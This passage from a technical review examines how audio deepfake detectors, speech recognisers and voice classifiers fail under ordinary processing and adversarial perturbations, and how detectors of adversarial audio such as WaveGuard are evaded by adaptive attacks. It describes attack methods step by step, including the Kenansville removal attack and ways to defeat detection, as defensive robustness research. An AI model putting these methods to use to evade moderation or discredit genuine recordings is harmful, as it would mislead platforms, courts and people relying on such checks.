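### Why the order of steps matters

Suppose one step doubles the volume and another cuts any sample above 0.5 back to 0.5. A sample at 0.4 becomes 0.5 if the doubling comes first, and 0.8 if the cut comes first.

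Order also matters with compression formats. If noise is added before heavy compression, the encoder uses part of its limited data on the noise and has less left for the voice. Noise added afterwards doesn't have this effect, because the speech has already been compressed. Order doesn't matter for a fixed filter and a room's echo. Both replace each sample with a fixed weighted sum of samples, and two such steps give the same result in either order, so a tester can skip one of the two orders.

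The table shows four of the chains that the team published but omits their settings. All four started from genuine speech. The detector's score runs from 0 for genuine to 1 for synthetic.

| First step | Second step | Third step | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated room, +0.39 | MP3, +0.33 | Noise reduction, +0.24 | +0.96 |
| Simulated room, +0.16 | Automatic volume control, +0.13 | MP3, +0.51 | +0.79 |
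| Artificial reverberation, +0.78 | Opus compression, +0.21 | – | +0.99 |
| Echo, +0.77 | Lost packets, +0.15 | – | +0.93 |

In the second row, volume control moves the score by only 0.13, but MP3 then has its largest effect. The team concludes that volume control increased the effect of MP3. That may be right, but the simulated room had quite different effects in the first two rows, so the settings or the clips must have differed. Running a chain in both orders on the same clip would test the conclusion directly, but the paper reports no such comparison.

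The size of a late step is also hard to interpret because the score can't exceed 1. After reverberation has added 0.78, later steps can add at most 0.22. A tester can reduce this problem by comparing log-odds, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), instead of the raw score *s*. On that scale, the increases from 0.50 to 0.73 and from 0.95 to 0.98 are both about one unit.

For longer chains, the team has designed a program that learns which type of step works best after which other type. It uses only the latest step, so it couldn't learn, for example, that MP3 works well after volume control only when an echo came first. The team has not yet reported results for it.

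### What eight clips can show

Four of the eight source clips were genuine speech from one public collection, and four were synthetic speech from another. The quality check rejected 12,558 (72%) of the 17,405 chains and kept 4,847. Among the chains it kept, the 100 largest shifts were all genuine speech moving towards "synthetic". The team suspects that the transformations leave marks resembling the glitches of early speech synthesisers, but hasn't tested this.

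This is strong evidence that the detector can wrongly reject clear, genuine speech after ordinary processing, but much weaker evidence of how often it does. Even if all four genuine clips had flipped, as few as 47% of genuine recordings could be vulnerable (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). The 100 chains also aren't 100 separate findings, since many probably share their first steps, and they could all come from one or two clips.

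The ranking may also exaggerate the asymmetry. The paper doesn't specify whether the program ranks chains for each clip or for all eight together. If it pools them, the genuine clips with large early shifts would fill most of the places at the next level, and the program would test few chains on synthetic speech. A list of the largest shifts can also leave out real failures. A chain that lowers a synthetic clip's score from 0.9 to 0.3 would make a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misclassify the clip, but a shift of 0.6 might not make the top 100. Testers should rank the two directions separately.

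The paper doesn't give the detector's threshold or the number of chains that changed the verdict, so readers can't calculate how often the search finds errors and compare that rate with other tests. If the threshold is 0.5 and the clips started near 0, the first step alone would have changed the verdict in all four two-step chains the paper reports. It is worth testing each step on its own before attributing a failure to the combination.

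### Do other detectors make the same mistake?

An earlier study with the same first author, *DeePen* (Müller, Kawa and colleagues, 2025), used many more clips but tested only one change at a time. It applied 17 changes to genuine and synthetic speech from two datasets. The table shows the share of clips that three unnamed commercial detectors labelled correctly, averaged across the detectors.

| Change | Genuine speech | Synthetic speech |
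|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 98% |
| Speed | 16% | 92% |
| Pitch | 19% | 93% |
| Echo | 51% | 97% |
| MP3 compression | 80% | 98% |
| Reverberation | 94% | 98% |
| Background music | 91% | 72% |
| Removal of low frequencies | 91% | 56% |

Changes of speed, pitch and echo mostly caused false alarms, as in Proteus, while adding music or removing low frequencies helped synthetic speech pass as genuine. The type of error also depends on the detector, since background music mainly caused false alarms on six open detectors. *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?* (2026) reports another exception to Proteus's asymmetry. Laying even a short non-speech sound over synthetic speech can reduce a leading detector's performance to near chance.

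Pitch changes may make a human voice look synthetic to the detector because they leave real traces of reconstruction. A common way to shift pitch is to stretch the recording with a phase vocoder, which splits the sound into frequencies and rebuilds it, and then resample the result. Many speech synthesisers also finish by building sound from a spectrogram. Whether labelling the altered voice synthetic counts as an error depends on the rule the tester set in advance for heavily processed genuine speech.

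Good sound quality doesn't prevent these failures. Li, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption*, tested ten detectors against 18 everyday changes, mostly at strengths that kept a predicted quality score of at least 3 out of 5. Most detectors did well with noise but much worse after compression or changes in pitch or speed. A short echo left the quality score above 4 but cut one detector's accuracy to 56%. The unaltered test was very easy because every synthetic clip imitated the same speaker, and nearly all the detectors scored above 98% on it. Detectors may do worse on more varied voices.

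In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by tracing which moments of a recording had influenced three detectors. Three researchers then listened to those moments in 100 clips. Most of the confident mistakes involved heavy compression, which reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds and leaves diffuse noise.

To test this, they imitated the flattening by turning down the loud parts of every clip and then raising the overall volume. With the thresholds fixed, false alarms on genuine speech rose from 4–5% to 8–12%, while the share of missed fakes changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The same kind of processing did almost no harm in the voice moderation tests described earlier, because it barely affects the words.

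Training can make this worse. Some developers teach detectors to recognise new speech generators by passing real speech through a neural codec and labelling the result "fake". Abdullah, Khan and Malik (2026), in *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection*, found that detectors trained this way degraded most when real and synthetic speech had both passed through such codecs. One detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and missed fakes are equally common) rose from 1% to 51% on one dataset. This measure can't show which kind of mistake increased, because it resets the threshold for each condition. The team infers that genuine speech is more likely to be flagged, which makes sense for a detector that has learned to treat codec traces as a sign of fake speech.

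### When someone disputes a real recording

False alarms matter to anyone who has to prove that a recording is real. A politician caught on tape could put the recording through a few ordinary processing steps, circulate that copy and cite the detector's result as evidence that it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get from doubts about genuine evidence. False alarms can also happen without any dishonesty, since a witness's only copy may be an echoing phone recording that several apps have compressed.

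*The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) points out that any threshold will label some genuine speech as fake. The rate can be high even when no one has searched for damaging changes. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025), Nguyen, Abuadbba and colleagues ran four published detectors on nearly 3,000 real clips. Three wrongly flagged 25%, 33% and 87% of them as fake. The fourth flagged none, but it missed 54% of the synthetic clips.

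Even a modest rise in false alarms can make a detector's flags much less reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 disputed recordings are synthetic. One detector that Staněk and colleagues tested would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag 38 genuine recordings, so 56% of its flags would be correct. After the flattening, it would wrongly flag about 93 genuine recordings, and only 34% of its flags would be correct.

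The owner of a disputed recording can usually respond best by producing the earliest copy and evidence of how it was made. In April 2026 the distributor TuneCore questioned whether the American band Zao had used generative AI on a new record, and the band published its recording sessions to show that it hadn't, according to 凤凰网's *当“疑似AI”成为原罪，音乐人如何自证清白？* (2026). US judges are considering changes to the rules of evidence for suspected deepfakes, although few cases had come up by October, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). A detector's result on a processed copy shouldn't decide such a case either way.

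### Ordinary and optimised changes on the same detectors

*Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (Uddin, Farooq and Malik, September 2025) is a benchmark of twelve detectors on five datasets. It allows a rough comparison between ordinary changes to audio and computed ones. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random synthetic clip a higher "synthetic" score than a random genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score genuine clips as more synthetic than synthetic ones. The table covers the six detectors that work directly from the audio samples. DeepFool, the only new attack here, repeatedly treats the model as linear and moves the audio towards the nearest point where the label would change.

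| Change | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Coarser rounding of samples | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.59 |
| Pitch | 0.57 |
| Added noise | 0.52 |
| DeepFool | 0.55 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.51 |
| FGSM | 0.35 |
| PGD | 0.09 |

The ordinary changes left the detectors little better than guessing. PGD reversed their rankings so thoroughly that they would have done well with their answers swapped. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner method had less effect on this measure, probably because they search for the smallest change that flips the label and stop soon after it flips.

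The team didn't match the strengths of the different kinds of change, so the benchmark can't show which kind is more dangerous at the same loudness. The pitch changes went as far as an octave, which any listener would notice. The team concludes that the optimised changes distort the audio less than the ordinary ones, but its own figures show a smaller average squared error for the ordinary changes on two of the five datasets.

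Several figures for the other six detectors, which work from spectrograms, can't be right. One entry pairs an equal error rate of 23% with an AUC of 0.54, but that error rate guarantees an AUC of at least 0.77², or 0.59. The finding that simple processing badly harms these detectors' performance is consistent with the other studies, but the benchmark's exact numbers need caution.

### Healthy voices that look ill

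Ordinary changes also cause false alarms in medical classifiers. Perelli, Panzino and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning-Based Voice Disorder Detection Systems*, tested six classifiers that label a voice as healthy or disordered. They altered only healthy recordings that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and tried to get the classifiers to label them as disordered.

Changing the pitch reduced the share that the classifiers recognised as healthy in every case. Adding a low hum reduced it more, and the loudest hums cut it from between 70% and 90% to below 40%. The tested frequencies include 50, 100 and 150 hertz, where European mains electricity can cause interference, so a badly shielded microphone might pick up a fainter version of the hum by accident.

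It is less clear whether the pitch change preserved the correct label. The team calls the five-semitone shift slight, but it would lower a 200-hertz voice to about 150 hertz. An unusual pitch can itself be a symptom, and no clinician judged the altered recordings. The smaller dataset also had only 100 healthy recordings. The team set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which would leave about 20 of those recordings, so one recording could move a result by about five percentage points.

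### Removing what listeners don't need

A search can work with even less than a library of effects. Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, devised an attack on speech recognition and speaker identification that adjusts a single number. They suspected that these systems rely on faint parts of speech that people don't need in order to understand it. The attack, usually known as Kenansville, works as follows:

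1. Split the recording into components, for example the steady tones of a Fourier transform.
2. Remove every component weaker than a threshold.
3. Rebuild the recording from what is left and send it to the recogniser.
4. If the transcript is still correct, raise the threshold. If it is wrong, lower the threshold to restore some of the sound. Then repeat.

Each query roughly halves the range of thresholds left to try. A one-second recording with 16,000 components therefore needs about 14 queries, and the team allowed at most 15. This search may not find the smallest removal that works, because it assumes that removing more sound always does more harm, and that needn't be true of a neural network.

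The removed components contain little of the sound's energy. In tests on 1,000 common English words, the attack eventually made all five recognisers mistranscribe at least 85% of the words, with less distortion than an ordinary mobile-phone codec adds. Vowels were the most vulnerable sounds. Altered recordings still caused errors after travelling over a real mobile network.

To check intelligibility, the team phoned 61 people and asked them to transcribe a partly altered conversation lasting about a minute. The team found no significant difference between how people heard the altered and unaltered parts. But the conversation gave listeners context that the recognisers didn't have with single words, so the two results don't directly compare people with machines. The team also only estimated transfer between recognisers, by comparing how much distortion each could withstand rather than by testing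 one on audio that another got wrong.

Kenansville starts from a guess about what the model relies on and uses a handful of transcripts to find how much to remove, without needing gradients or scores. The noise-reduction step in one of Proteus's chains similarly mutes the parts of a recording that fall below an estimated noise level. Noise reduction and compression both discard sound that listeners are unlikely to miss, so a tester should try each alone, at gradually increasing strength, before searching for combinations.

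## Compare worst-case failures with failures in random noise

Searching for adversarial examples and testing in background noise both find recordings that a classifier gets wrong. Luo and colleagues treat robustness to adversarial examples and robustness to noise as separate properties. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that both kinds of error come from the same weakness. If they are right, a noise test, which takes little computation, gives a tester some idea of how close the nearest adversarial example is.

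### How far away is the nearest error?

A one-second recording can be treated as a point in a space with 16,000 dimensions, one for each sample. Changing the recording moves the point by a distance equal to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The classifier gets the recordings in some regions of this space wrong. A noise test measures how often noisy copies of a clip land in those regions, while an attack looks for the point in them closest to the clip.

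For a linear classifier, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and the result of the noise test fixes the distance to the nearest error:

*d* = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here *d* is the distance from the clean clip to the nearest error. The tester adds Gaussian noise, an independent random number for each audio sample, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. μ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. Φ(*t*) is the probability that a number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *t*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If μ is 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

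The formula works because noise moves the clip in all 16,000 dimensions, but only movement along the shortest route to the boundary can take it across. That movement has a standard deviation of σ regardless of the number of dimensions, so it exceeds *d* with probability Φ(−*d*/σ). Setting this probability equal to μ and rearranging gives the formula.

Noise in the other 15,999 directions makes the clip noisier without moving it closer to the boundary. A typical noisy copy is σ√16,000, or about 126.5σ, from the original. With a 1% error rate, the nearest error is about 2.33σ away, which is about 54 times closer. The adversarial change is therefore about 35 decibels quieter than the noise (20 log₁₀(126.5/2.33)). If a linear classifier gets 1% of copies wrong at an SNR of 20 decibels, it must have an adversarial example at an SNR of about 55 decibels.

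| Noisy copies misclassified | Distance to the nearest error | Adversarial change is quieter by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28σ | 39.9 dB |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 34.7 dB |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 32.2 dB |
| One in a million | 4.75σ | 28.5 dB |

Cutting the classifier's error rate in random noise from 10% to one in a million, a factor of 100,000, raises the perturbation level an attacker needs by only about 11 decibels.

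The linear classifier in the search section missed an insult when every sample was changed by 65 on the 16-bit scale. Random noise would need a σ of about 3,500 on the same scale to make the classifier miss one copy in 100. Noise as quiet as the attack would succeed about once in 10³⁴⁷⁷ attempts, so testing with it would in practice never find the error. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) argues more generally that searching for this weakness with random changes may take an amount of computation that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

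Researchers knew about the gap between random and worst-case changes before Ford and colleagues' work. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi (2015) showed that for linear classifiers the gap grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. Fawzi (2016) extended this result in *Robustness of classifiers* to classifiers whose decision boundaries curve only slightly.

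### What Ford and colleagues found on images

A neural network's boundary isn't flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from the formula. They tested only image networks, on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 and the photographs of ImageNet. For each picture, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what the noise errors would predict for a flat boundary. The team concludes that the closeness of adversarial examples needs no special explanation.

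The formula's prediction can be much further off for a single picture. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted an error with the label "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A tester who applies the formula to a classifier with several categories should therefore count every wrong label in the noise test, since the nearest error may have a label the tester would otherwise have ignored.

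Ford and colleagues also give an argument that works for an error region of any shape, not just one with a flat boundary. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is a fact about Gaussian noise, so it holds for sound too. But it only bounds the distance from noisy copies, and the clean clip could still be far from any error.

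Networks trained on adversarial examples also did better in noise, and networks trained on noise became somewhat harder to attack. Several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from attackers didn't improve accuracy in noise either, so a noise test would have raised doubts about them early. The exception was a network for handwritten digits that became harder to attack after training against small attacks, but was only 78% accurate in Gaussian noise, compared with 97% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to its decision boundary, which is far from flat.

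### Does the link hold for speech?

The audio evidence is less direct, because most of it compares transcription errors, not distances to a decision boundary. *There is more than one kind of robustness* (Olivier and Raj, 2022) tested Whisper on 75 clips of read speech and measured word error rates in white noise at an SNR of 0 decibels and under PGD attacks at an SNR of 40 decibels. It ran the same tests on a recogniser from the SpeechBrain toolkit trained on much less data.

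| Model | White noise, 0 dB | PGD attack, 40 dB |
|---|---|---|
| SpeechBrain | 89.1% | 63.2% |
| Whisper tiny | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Whisper base | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Whisper small | 52.0% | 61.5% |
| Whisper medium | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Whisper large | 32.6% | 34.1% |

Olivier and Raj conclude that Whisper's resistance to noise doesn't carry over to attacks. Their best evidence is the small Whisper model, which is the closest in size to the SpeechBrain model. It did far better than the SpeechBrain model in noise but hardly any better under attack.

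Within the Whisper family, though, the two columns rise and fall together. At every model size, the attack did about as much damage as noise 40 decibels louder, which is roughly the gap we would expect from a flat boundary. The formula can't give an exact figure here because a transcript can go wrong in many ways. It seems that a larger model helps against both the attack and noise, while Whisper's huge and varied training data helps mainly against noise.

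*Speech Robust Bench*, by Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), is harder to reconcile with the link. It tests speech recognisers under 114 difficult conditions, and its main results cover nine English models. The rank correlation between damage from white noise and damage from per-clip PGD attacks is about −0.6, so the models least affected by noise tended to be the most affected by attacks. A large version of wav2vec 2.0 performed worst of the nine in noise and best under attack.

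Nine models, several of them closely related, are too few to establish a trend. The attack may also have been weaker on some designs than on others. In the study of live speech by Xie and colleagues, PGD did less damage to wav2vec 2.0 than an attack that had less information, so wav2vec 2.0's good result may be partly due to PGD failing to find the most damaging changes.

The third piece of evidence comes from models that differ only in their training. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, trained four types of recogniser with and without added noise and echo. In one type, word errors in noise fell from 19.5% to 11.5%, and the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 88% to 74%. A second also improved clearly in noise, and attacks on it had to be about 4 decibels louder. The other two barely improved in noise,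 and the attack still succeeded every time. These results fit the link between accuracy in noise and resistance to attack, but another does not. When they trained the wav2vec model with speed changes alone, attacks had to be almost 6 decibels louder, although its errors in noise hardly changed.

Errors in random noise are therefore fair evidence that a model has adversarial examples close by, but they don't reliably show which of two differently trained models is harder to attack.

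Failures in random noise can also help a tester check a search for worst-case failures. For one seed clip, the tester makes 1,000 noisy copies at each of several noise levels and finds the level, σ, at which the classifier mislabels about ten. The formula then predicts that the nearest error is at a distance of 2.33σ, which the tester compares with the smallest error-causing change the search found. The count can be approximate because doubling or halving the error rate changes the predicted distance by only about 12%. If the search's smallest change is several times the predicted distance, the search may have stopped too early, though a curved boundary could also explain the gap. If a yes-or-no classifier mislabels more than half of the noisy copies, the formula doesn't apply to that clip at that noise level, because noise around a correctly labelled clip can't cross a single flat boundary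 more than half the time.

All of this assumes that the noise leaves the correct label unchanged, which listeners need to confirm when the noise is loud.

### Changes that aren't random noise

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) extends the analysis to noise whose samples depend on each other, as they do in a low rumble. The extended theory still doesn't cover a change of pitch, which moves the recording a long way in a direction that depends on the recording itself. A tester could make a million noisy copies of an insult without producing one that sounds like the same insult at a higher pitch, so the error rate on those copies needn't predict what the classifier does with the higher voice. The same is true for reverberation and for a word that the speaker says differently.

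Two recognisers in Shah and colleagues' benchmark show how large the difference can be. Each score is the increase in word errors, adjusted for how badly the condition degrades the sound, so lower is better.

| Condition | Canary | Whisper large |
|---|---|---|
| White noise | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Special effects, such as pitch, speed and tremolo | 15.0 | 2.8 |
| Echo and room acoustics | 15.3 | 4.5 |

A noise test would have rated these models equal. The rank correlation between the nine models' results with white noise and with special effects is about 0.7, so a model that does very badly in noise will probably do badly with effects too. But a noise test can't distinguish between the good models. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) similarly reports that noise at 10 decibels had little effect on overall word errors, while strong reverberation raised them for some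 models.

Ford and colleagues also saw this on images. Training on noise or on adversarial examples made their networks worse at recognising pictures with fog or low contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55% of the time and the ordinary one 86%. In another test, a network correctly classified 57% of very noisy pictures, but only 10% when the same kind of pictures had also been JPEG-compressed, a change people could hardly see. Most voice chat is compressed too, so testing with noise on uncompressed clips may overestimate a classifier's accuracy.

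Changes in speaking style can also cause failures that noise doesn't predict. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) compares recordings of 107 people who read the same passage normally and in a whisper. Whispering changed the word error rate by less than one percentage point for several systems, but raised it from 1.5% to 11.5% for a copy of Whisper that the researchers ran themselves. When a separate speech detector decided which audio to pass to Whisper, the rate rose from 1.0% to 42.9%, mostly because words were missing from the transcripts. The detector had discarded the audio before Whisper received it, so no noise test of Whisper alone would have found the problem.

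### Distortions that people tolerate

Psychologists have been distorting speech since the 1950s to find out what listeners need in order to understand it. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) applied the same distortions to recorded audiobooks, tested four speech-recognition networks on the distorted recordings, and compared the networks' results with published results for people.

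| Distortion | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Play each short stretch backwards | Understand everything up to about 50 milliseconds a stretch, and some words beyond 100 | Much the same |
| Shuffle the samples within each stretch | Lose the words at far shorter stretches | Much the same, with nothing left at about 2 milliseconds |
| Speed up or slow down | Cope less and less, up to a factor of three or four | Much the same, and also worse with speeding up |
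| Replace regular stretches with silence or noise | Understand well at some lengths and badly at others | Differ from each other, with wav2vec 2.0 closest to people |
| Speed up, then insert silences | Recover most of what the speeding up cost them | Get steadily worse |

The first two rows differ because playing a stretch backwards preserves the strength of each frequency within it, while shuffling does not. None of the networks had trained on these distortions, so the similarities suggest that people and networks rely on some of the same features of speech. Adolfi and colleagues caution that if the information about words is concentrated in certain parts of the signal, damage to those parts will impair recognition by any listener, however it works.

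The last row is the most useful for a tester. The researchers sped up the speech without changing its pitch, cut it into short pieces and put silence between them. People understand this "repackaged" speech best when the silences bring it back to about its original length, but all four networks got worse as the silences grew, at every setting tested. One theory is that the brain, unlike these networks, processes speech in a rhythm of its own and needs the pauses to catch up.

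Repackaged speech is therefore a good candidate for a change that keeps the words clear to people but defeats a recogniser. It is unclear whether it would still defeat newer networks, since those tested date from 2020 or earlier. The comparison is also loose, because Adolfi and colleagues judged by eye whether the curves had similar shapes, and the people in the older experiments had heard different recordings.

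### Sounds that only the model recognises

A network can also ignore differences that matter to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) looked for such cases in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is a sound that produces nearly the same activity inside a network as a real recording, however different the two may sound. To make one, a program does the following:

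1. Run a real recording through the network and save the activations at one stage.
2. Start again from white noise and run that through the network.
3. Use the gradient to change the noise so that its activations at that stage come closer to the saved ones.
4. Repeat until they match closely and the network gives both sounds the same label.

The team did this with two networks that identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. Twenty people listened to the metamers and chose from the same 793 words. They recognised the words in many of the metamers made from the early stages. Metamers from the late stages sounded like noise, and people did little better than chance, although the networks still recognised the words. The signal described earlier, which three genre classifiers labelled "classical", is a similar case.

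The first section's definition of failure excludes metamers because it requires listeners to give the changed recording its original label, so a test suite built on it could miss this weakness completely. A tester worried about false alarms should count separately how often the classifier still reports abuse after listeners can no longer hear any speech.

Training on adversarial examples generally made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but training on random changes of the same size did not. The geometry above may explain this, since a random change of that size barely moves the recording towards the boundary and gives the network little to learn from. Ford and colleagues trained with much larger noise. However, among the adversarially trained sound networks, those that were harder to attack didn't have clearly more recognisable metamers, so a tester can't infer either property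 from the other.

Much of the mismatch seems to be specific to each network. Feather and colleagues found that when people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, which covers only images, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) built metamers on several convolutional networks at once. Other networks recognised these more often than metamers built on a single network. A second classifier with a different design may therefore reject many of the noises that fool the first, which would leave fewer for people to check.

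## Test a failed clip for signs of optimisation

Suppose a player reports an insult that listeners hear clearly but the classifier missed, giving it a score of 0.41. Nobody has an unaltered version for comparison. Someone may have added a computed perturbation, the speaker may have disguised the words, or noise from a nearby fan may have affected the score. Researchers have built detectors that try to recognise computed perturbations from the recording alone.

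Most of these detectors exploit the fragility of computed changes, which even a slight delay can ruin, as described earlier. Ordinary clear speech is much less fragile, so a recogniser usually outputs the same words after software rounds the samples a little more coarsely. The detector alters the clip slightly and treats it as adversarial if the output changes a lot.

### Alter the clip and compare the transcripts

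WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues built for speech recognisers, works as follows:

1. Transcribe the clip.
2. Alter the clip slightly and transcribe it again.
3. Count the single-character changes needed to turn one transcript into the other, and divide by the length of the longer one. This is the character error rate.
4. Flag the clip if the rate is above a threshold chosen on clips of known origin.

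The team tried five alterations, including these three. Requantising rounds each sample to one of 64 levels instead of 65,536. Resampling reduces the clip to 6,000 samples a second, then interpolates the missing samples. Filtering turns down the highest and lowest frequencies.

The other two alterations rebuild the speech from a compact description. Mel inversion reduces the clip to a spectrogram with 80 frequency bands, spaced to match human hearing, and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding describes each 25-millisecond slice as a filter that imitates the speaker's vocal tract, then passes random noise through that filter.

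In one example, an attack made the recogniser DeepSpeech output "browse to evil dot com". After Mel inversion, DeepSpeech output the sentence the person actually spoke, with one letter missing. The transcript of the unattacked recording stayed the same under all five alterations.

The table shows how often WaveGuard correctly sorted clips into attacked and clean, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would score 50%.

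| Alteration | Carlini and Wagner | Masked attack | Attack built for rooms | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requantising | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Resampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The first three attacks plant a phrase unrelated to the speech, so almost any alteration that disrupts the attack changes most of the transcript. A universal perturbation only garbles the words, so an alteration changes less. Making a classifier miss an insult doesn't require a particular wrong output either, so the last column is probably the better guide for voice moderation.

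The same idea works for classifiers that output a label. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, altered one-second spoken commands in six ways, including MP3 compression and two codecs used for internet calls. They flagged a clip if at least two alterations changed its label. This test caught 91.2% of the adversarial clips and wrongly flagged about 6% of the natural ones. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) describes a detector that instead adds random noise to chosen frequency bands, and reports that it caught 93.5% of adversarial commands.

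Speaker verification systems output a similarity score, and many attack detectors for these systems measure how far that score moves after a generative model has cleaned the recording. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* that such detectors do much worse on unfamiliar data. They built a collection of 628,000 attacked clips, some played through real loudspeakers, covering eight verification models. Their own detector, trained only on genuine speech, had an equal error rate of 11.2% on this collection.

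### How loud an attack must be to defeat WaveGuard

Those results for WaveGuard come from attacks designed without knowledge of the detector. Hussain and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which searches for a change δ that makes the recogniser output the target phrase *t* both before and after the alteration *g*:

minimise loss(*x* + δ, *t*) + loss(*g*(*x* + δ), *t*), with no sample changed by more than ε

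They raised the limit ε until the detector did no better than guessing. The table gives the average peak of the resulting perturbations on the 16-bit scale.

| Alteration used by the detector | Peak change | Relative to the clip's peak | Increase over no detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | −45 dB | – |
| Filtering | 92 | −44 dB | 1 dB |
| Requantising | 215 | −37 dB | 9 dB |
| Resampling | 342 | −33 dB | 13 dB |
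| Linear predictive coding | 2,167 | −17 dB | 29 dB |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15 dB | 30 dB |

Filtering offered almost no protection once the attacker knew about it. Mel inversion and linear predictive coding worked much better, probably because they keep little except the features that carry speech, which the attacker then has to change. With the limit at 500, Mel inversion still sorted 95.5% of clips correctly.

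This protection matters most when an attacker needs to stay unnoticed. At −15 decibels, the perturbation's peak is about 18% of the clip's peak. People would certainly hear that, but someone shouting abuse in a game may not mind. A listening test would have to show whether people can still understand the words. The attack also had to put an exact phrase in both transcripts, so a quieter change would probably be enough to make a classifier miss an insult.

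### Compare the first part with the whole

The temporal-dependency test doesn't require altering the audio. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, transcribe the first part of a clip, usually half, on its own. They then transcribe the whole clip and flag it if the matching part of that transcript differs too much from the first transcript.

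A recogniser transcribed the first half of a clean recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home" as "then good bye said the raps". After an attack made it transcribe the whole clip as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", it transcribed the first half alone as "he goes cancer". The recogniser uses later sounds to interpret earlier ones, and the attack had tuned the perturbation to the complete recording.

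On two collections of English speech, the test reached AUCs of 0.93 and 0.94 against Carlini and Wagner's attack (guessing would score 0.5). The team didn't try the test on one-second commands, which are too short to divide usefully and about as short as many insults in voice chat.

Yang and colleagues tried to defeat their own test. Perturbing only the first half of a clip rarely worked, and joining two separately attacked halves failed. Attacking the first half and the whole clip together succeeded when the attacker knew where the test would cut, lowering the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.64, depending on how the test compared the transcripts. The test did better when it chose the cut at random, and they concluded that this version was robust.

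*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) overturned that conclusion. Some of the earlier attacks had failed even with no limit on loudness, which suggested that the search was broken. The paper's new attack searched for a perturbation that worked on the whole clip and also on its first quarter, half and three quarters. It fooled both the recogniser and the random-cut detector every time. The median peak change rose only from 41 to 46 on the 16-bit scale, an increase of about 1 decibel.

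The test can also fail against an attack that wasn't designed to beat it. Abdullah and colleagues tried it on Kenansville, which removes faint parts of the speech, and measured an AUC of 0.527, barely better than guessing. Kenansville doesn't try to make the recogniser output a chosen phrase, so the recogniser probably makes similar mistakes on the first half of a clip whether or not the rest follows. The team discarded about a fifth of the attacked clips because they produced no transcript. Two empty transcripts match perfectly, so keeping those clips would have made the test look worse.

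In a later comparison on seven other recognisers, the same test reached an average AUC of 0.78 against the Kenansville attack. The attack there removed a lot of sound and caused word error rates of 41% to 74%, so the difference from the earlier result may come from the attack's strength as well as from the recognisers.

### Look at the model's own numbers

That comparison comes from Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, whose detector measures how uncertain a recogniser is. At each moment, a recogniser gives every possible letter or word fragment a probability. If it gives one of them nearly all the probability, it is confident. DistriBlock summarises these probabilities in several ways, including the entropy

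*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

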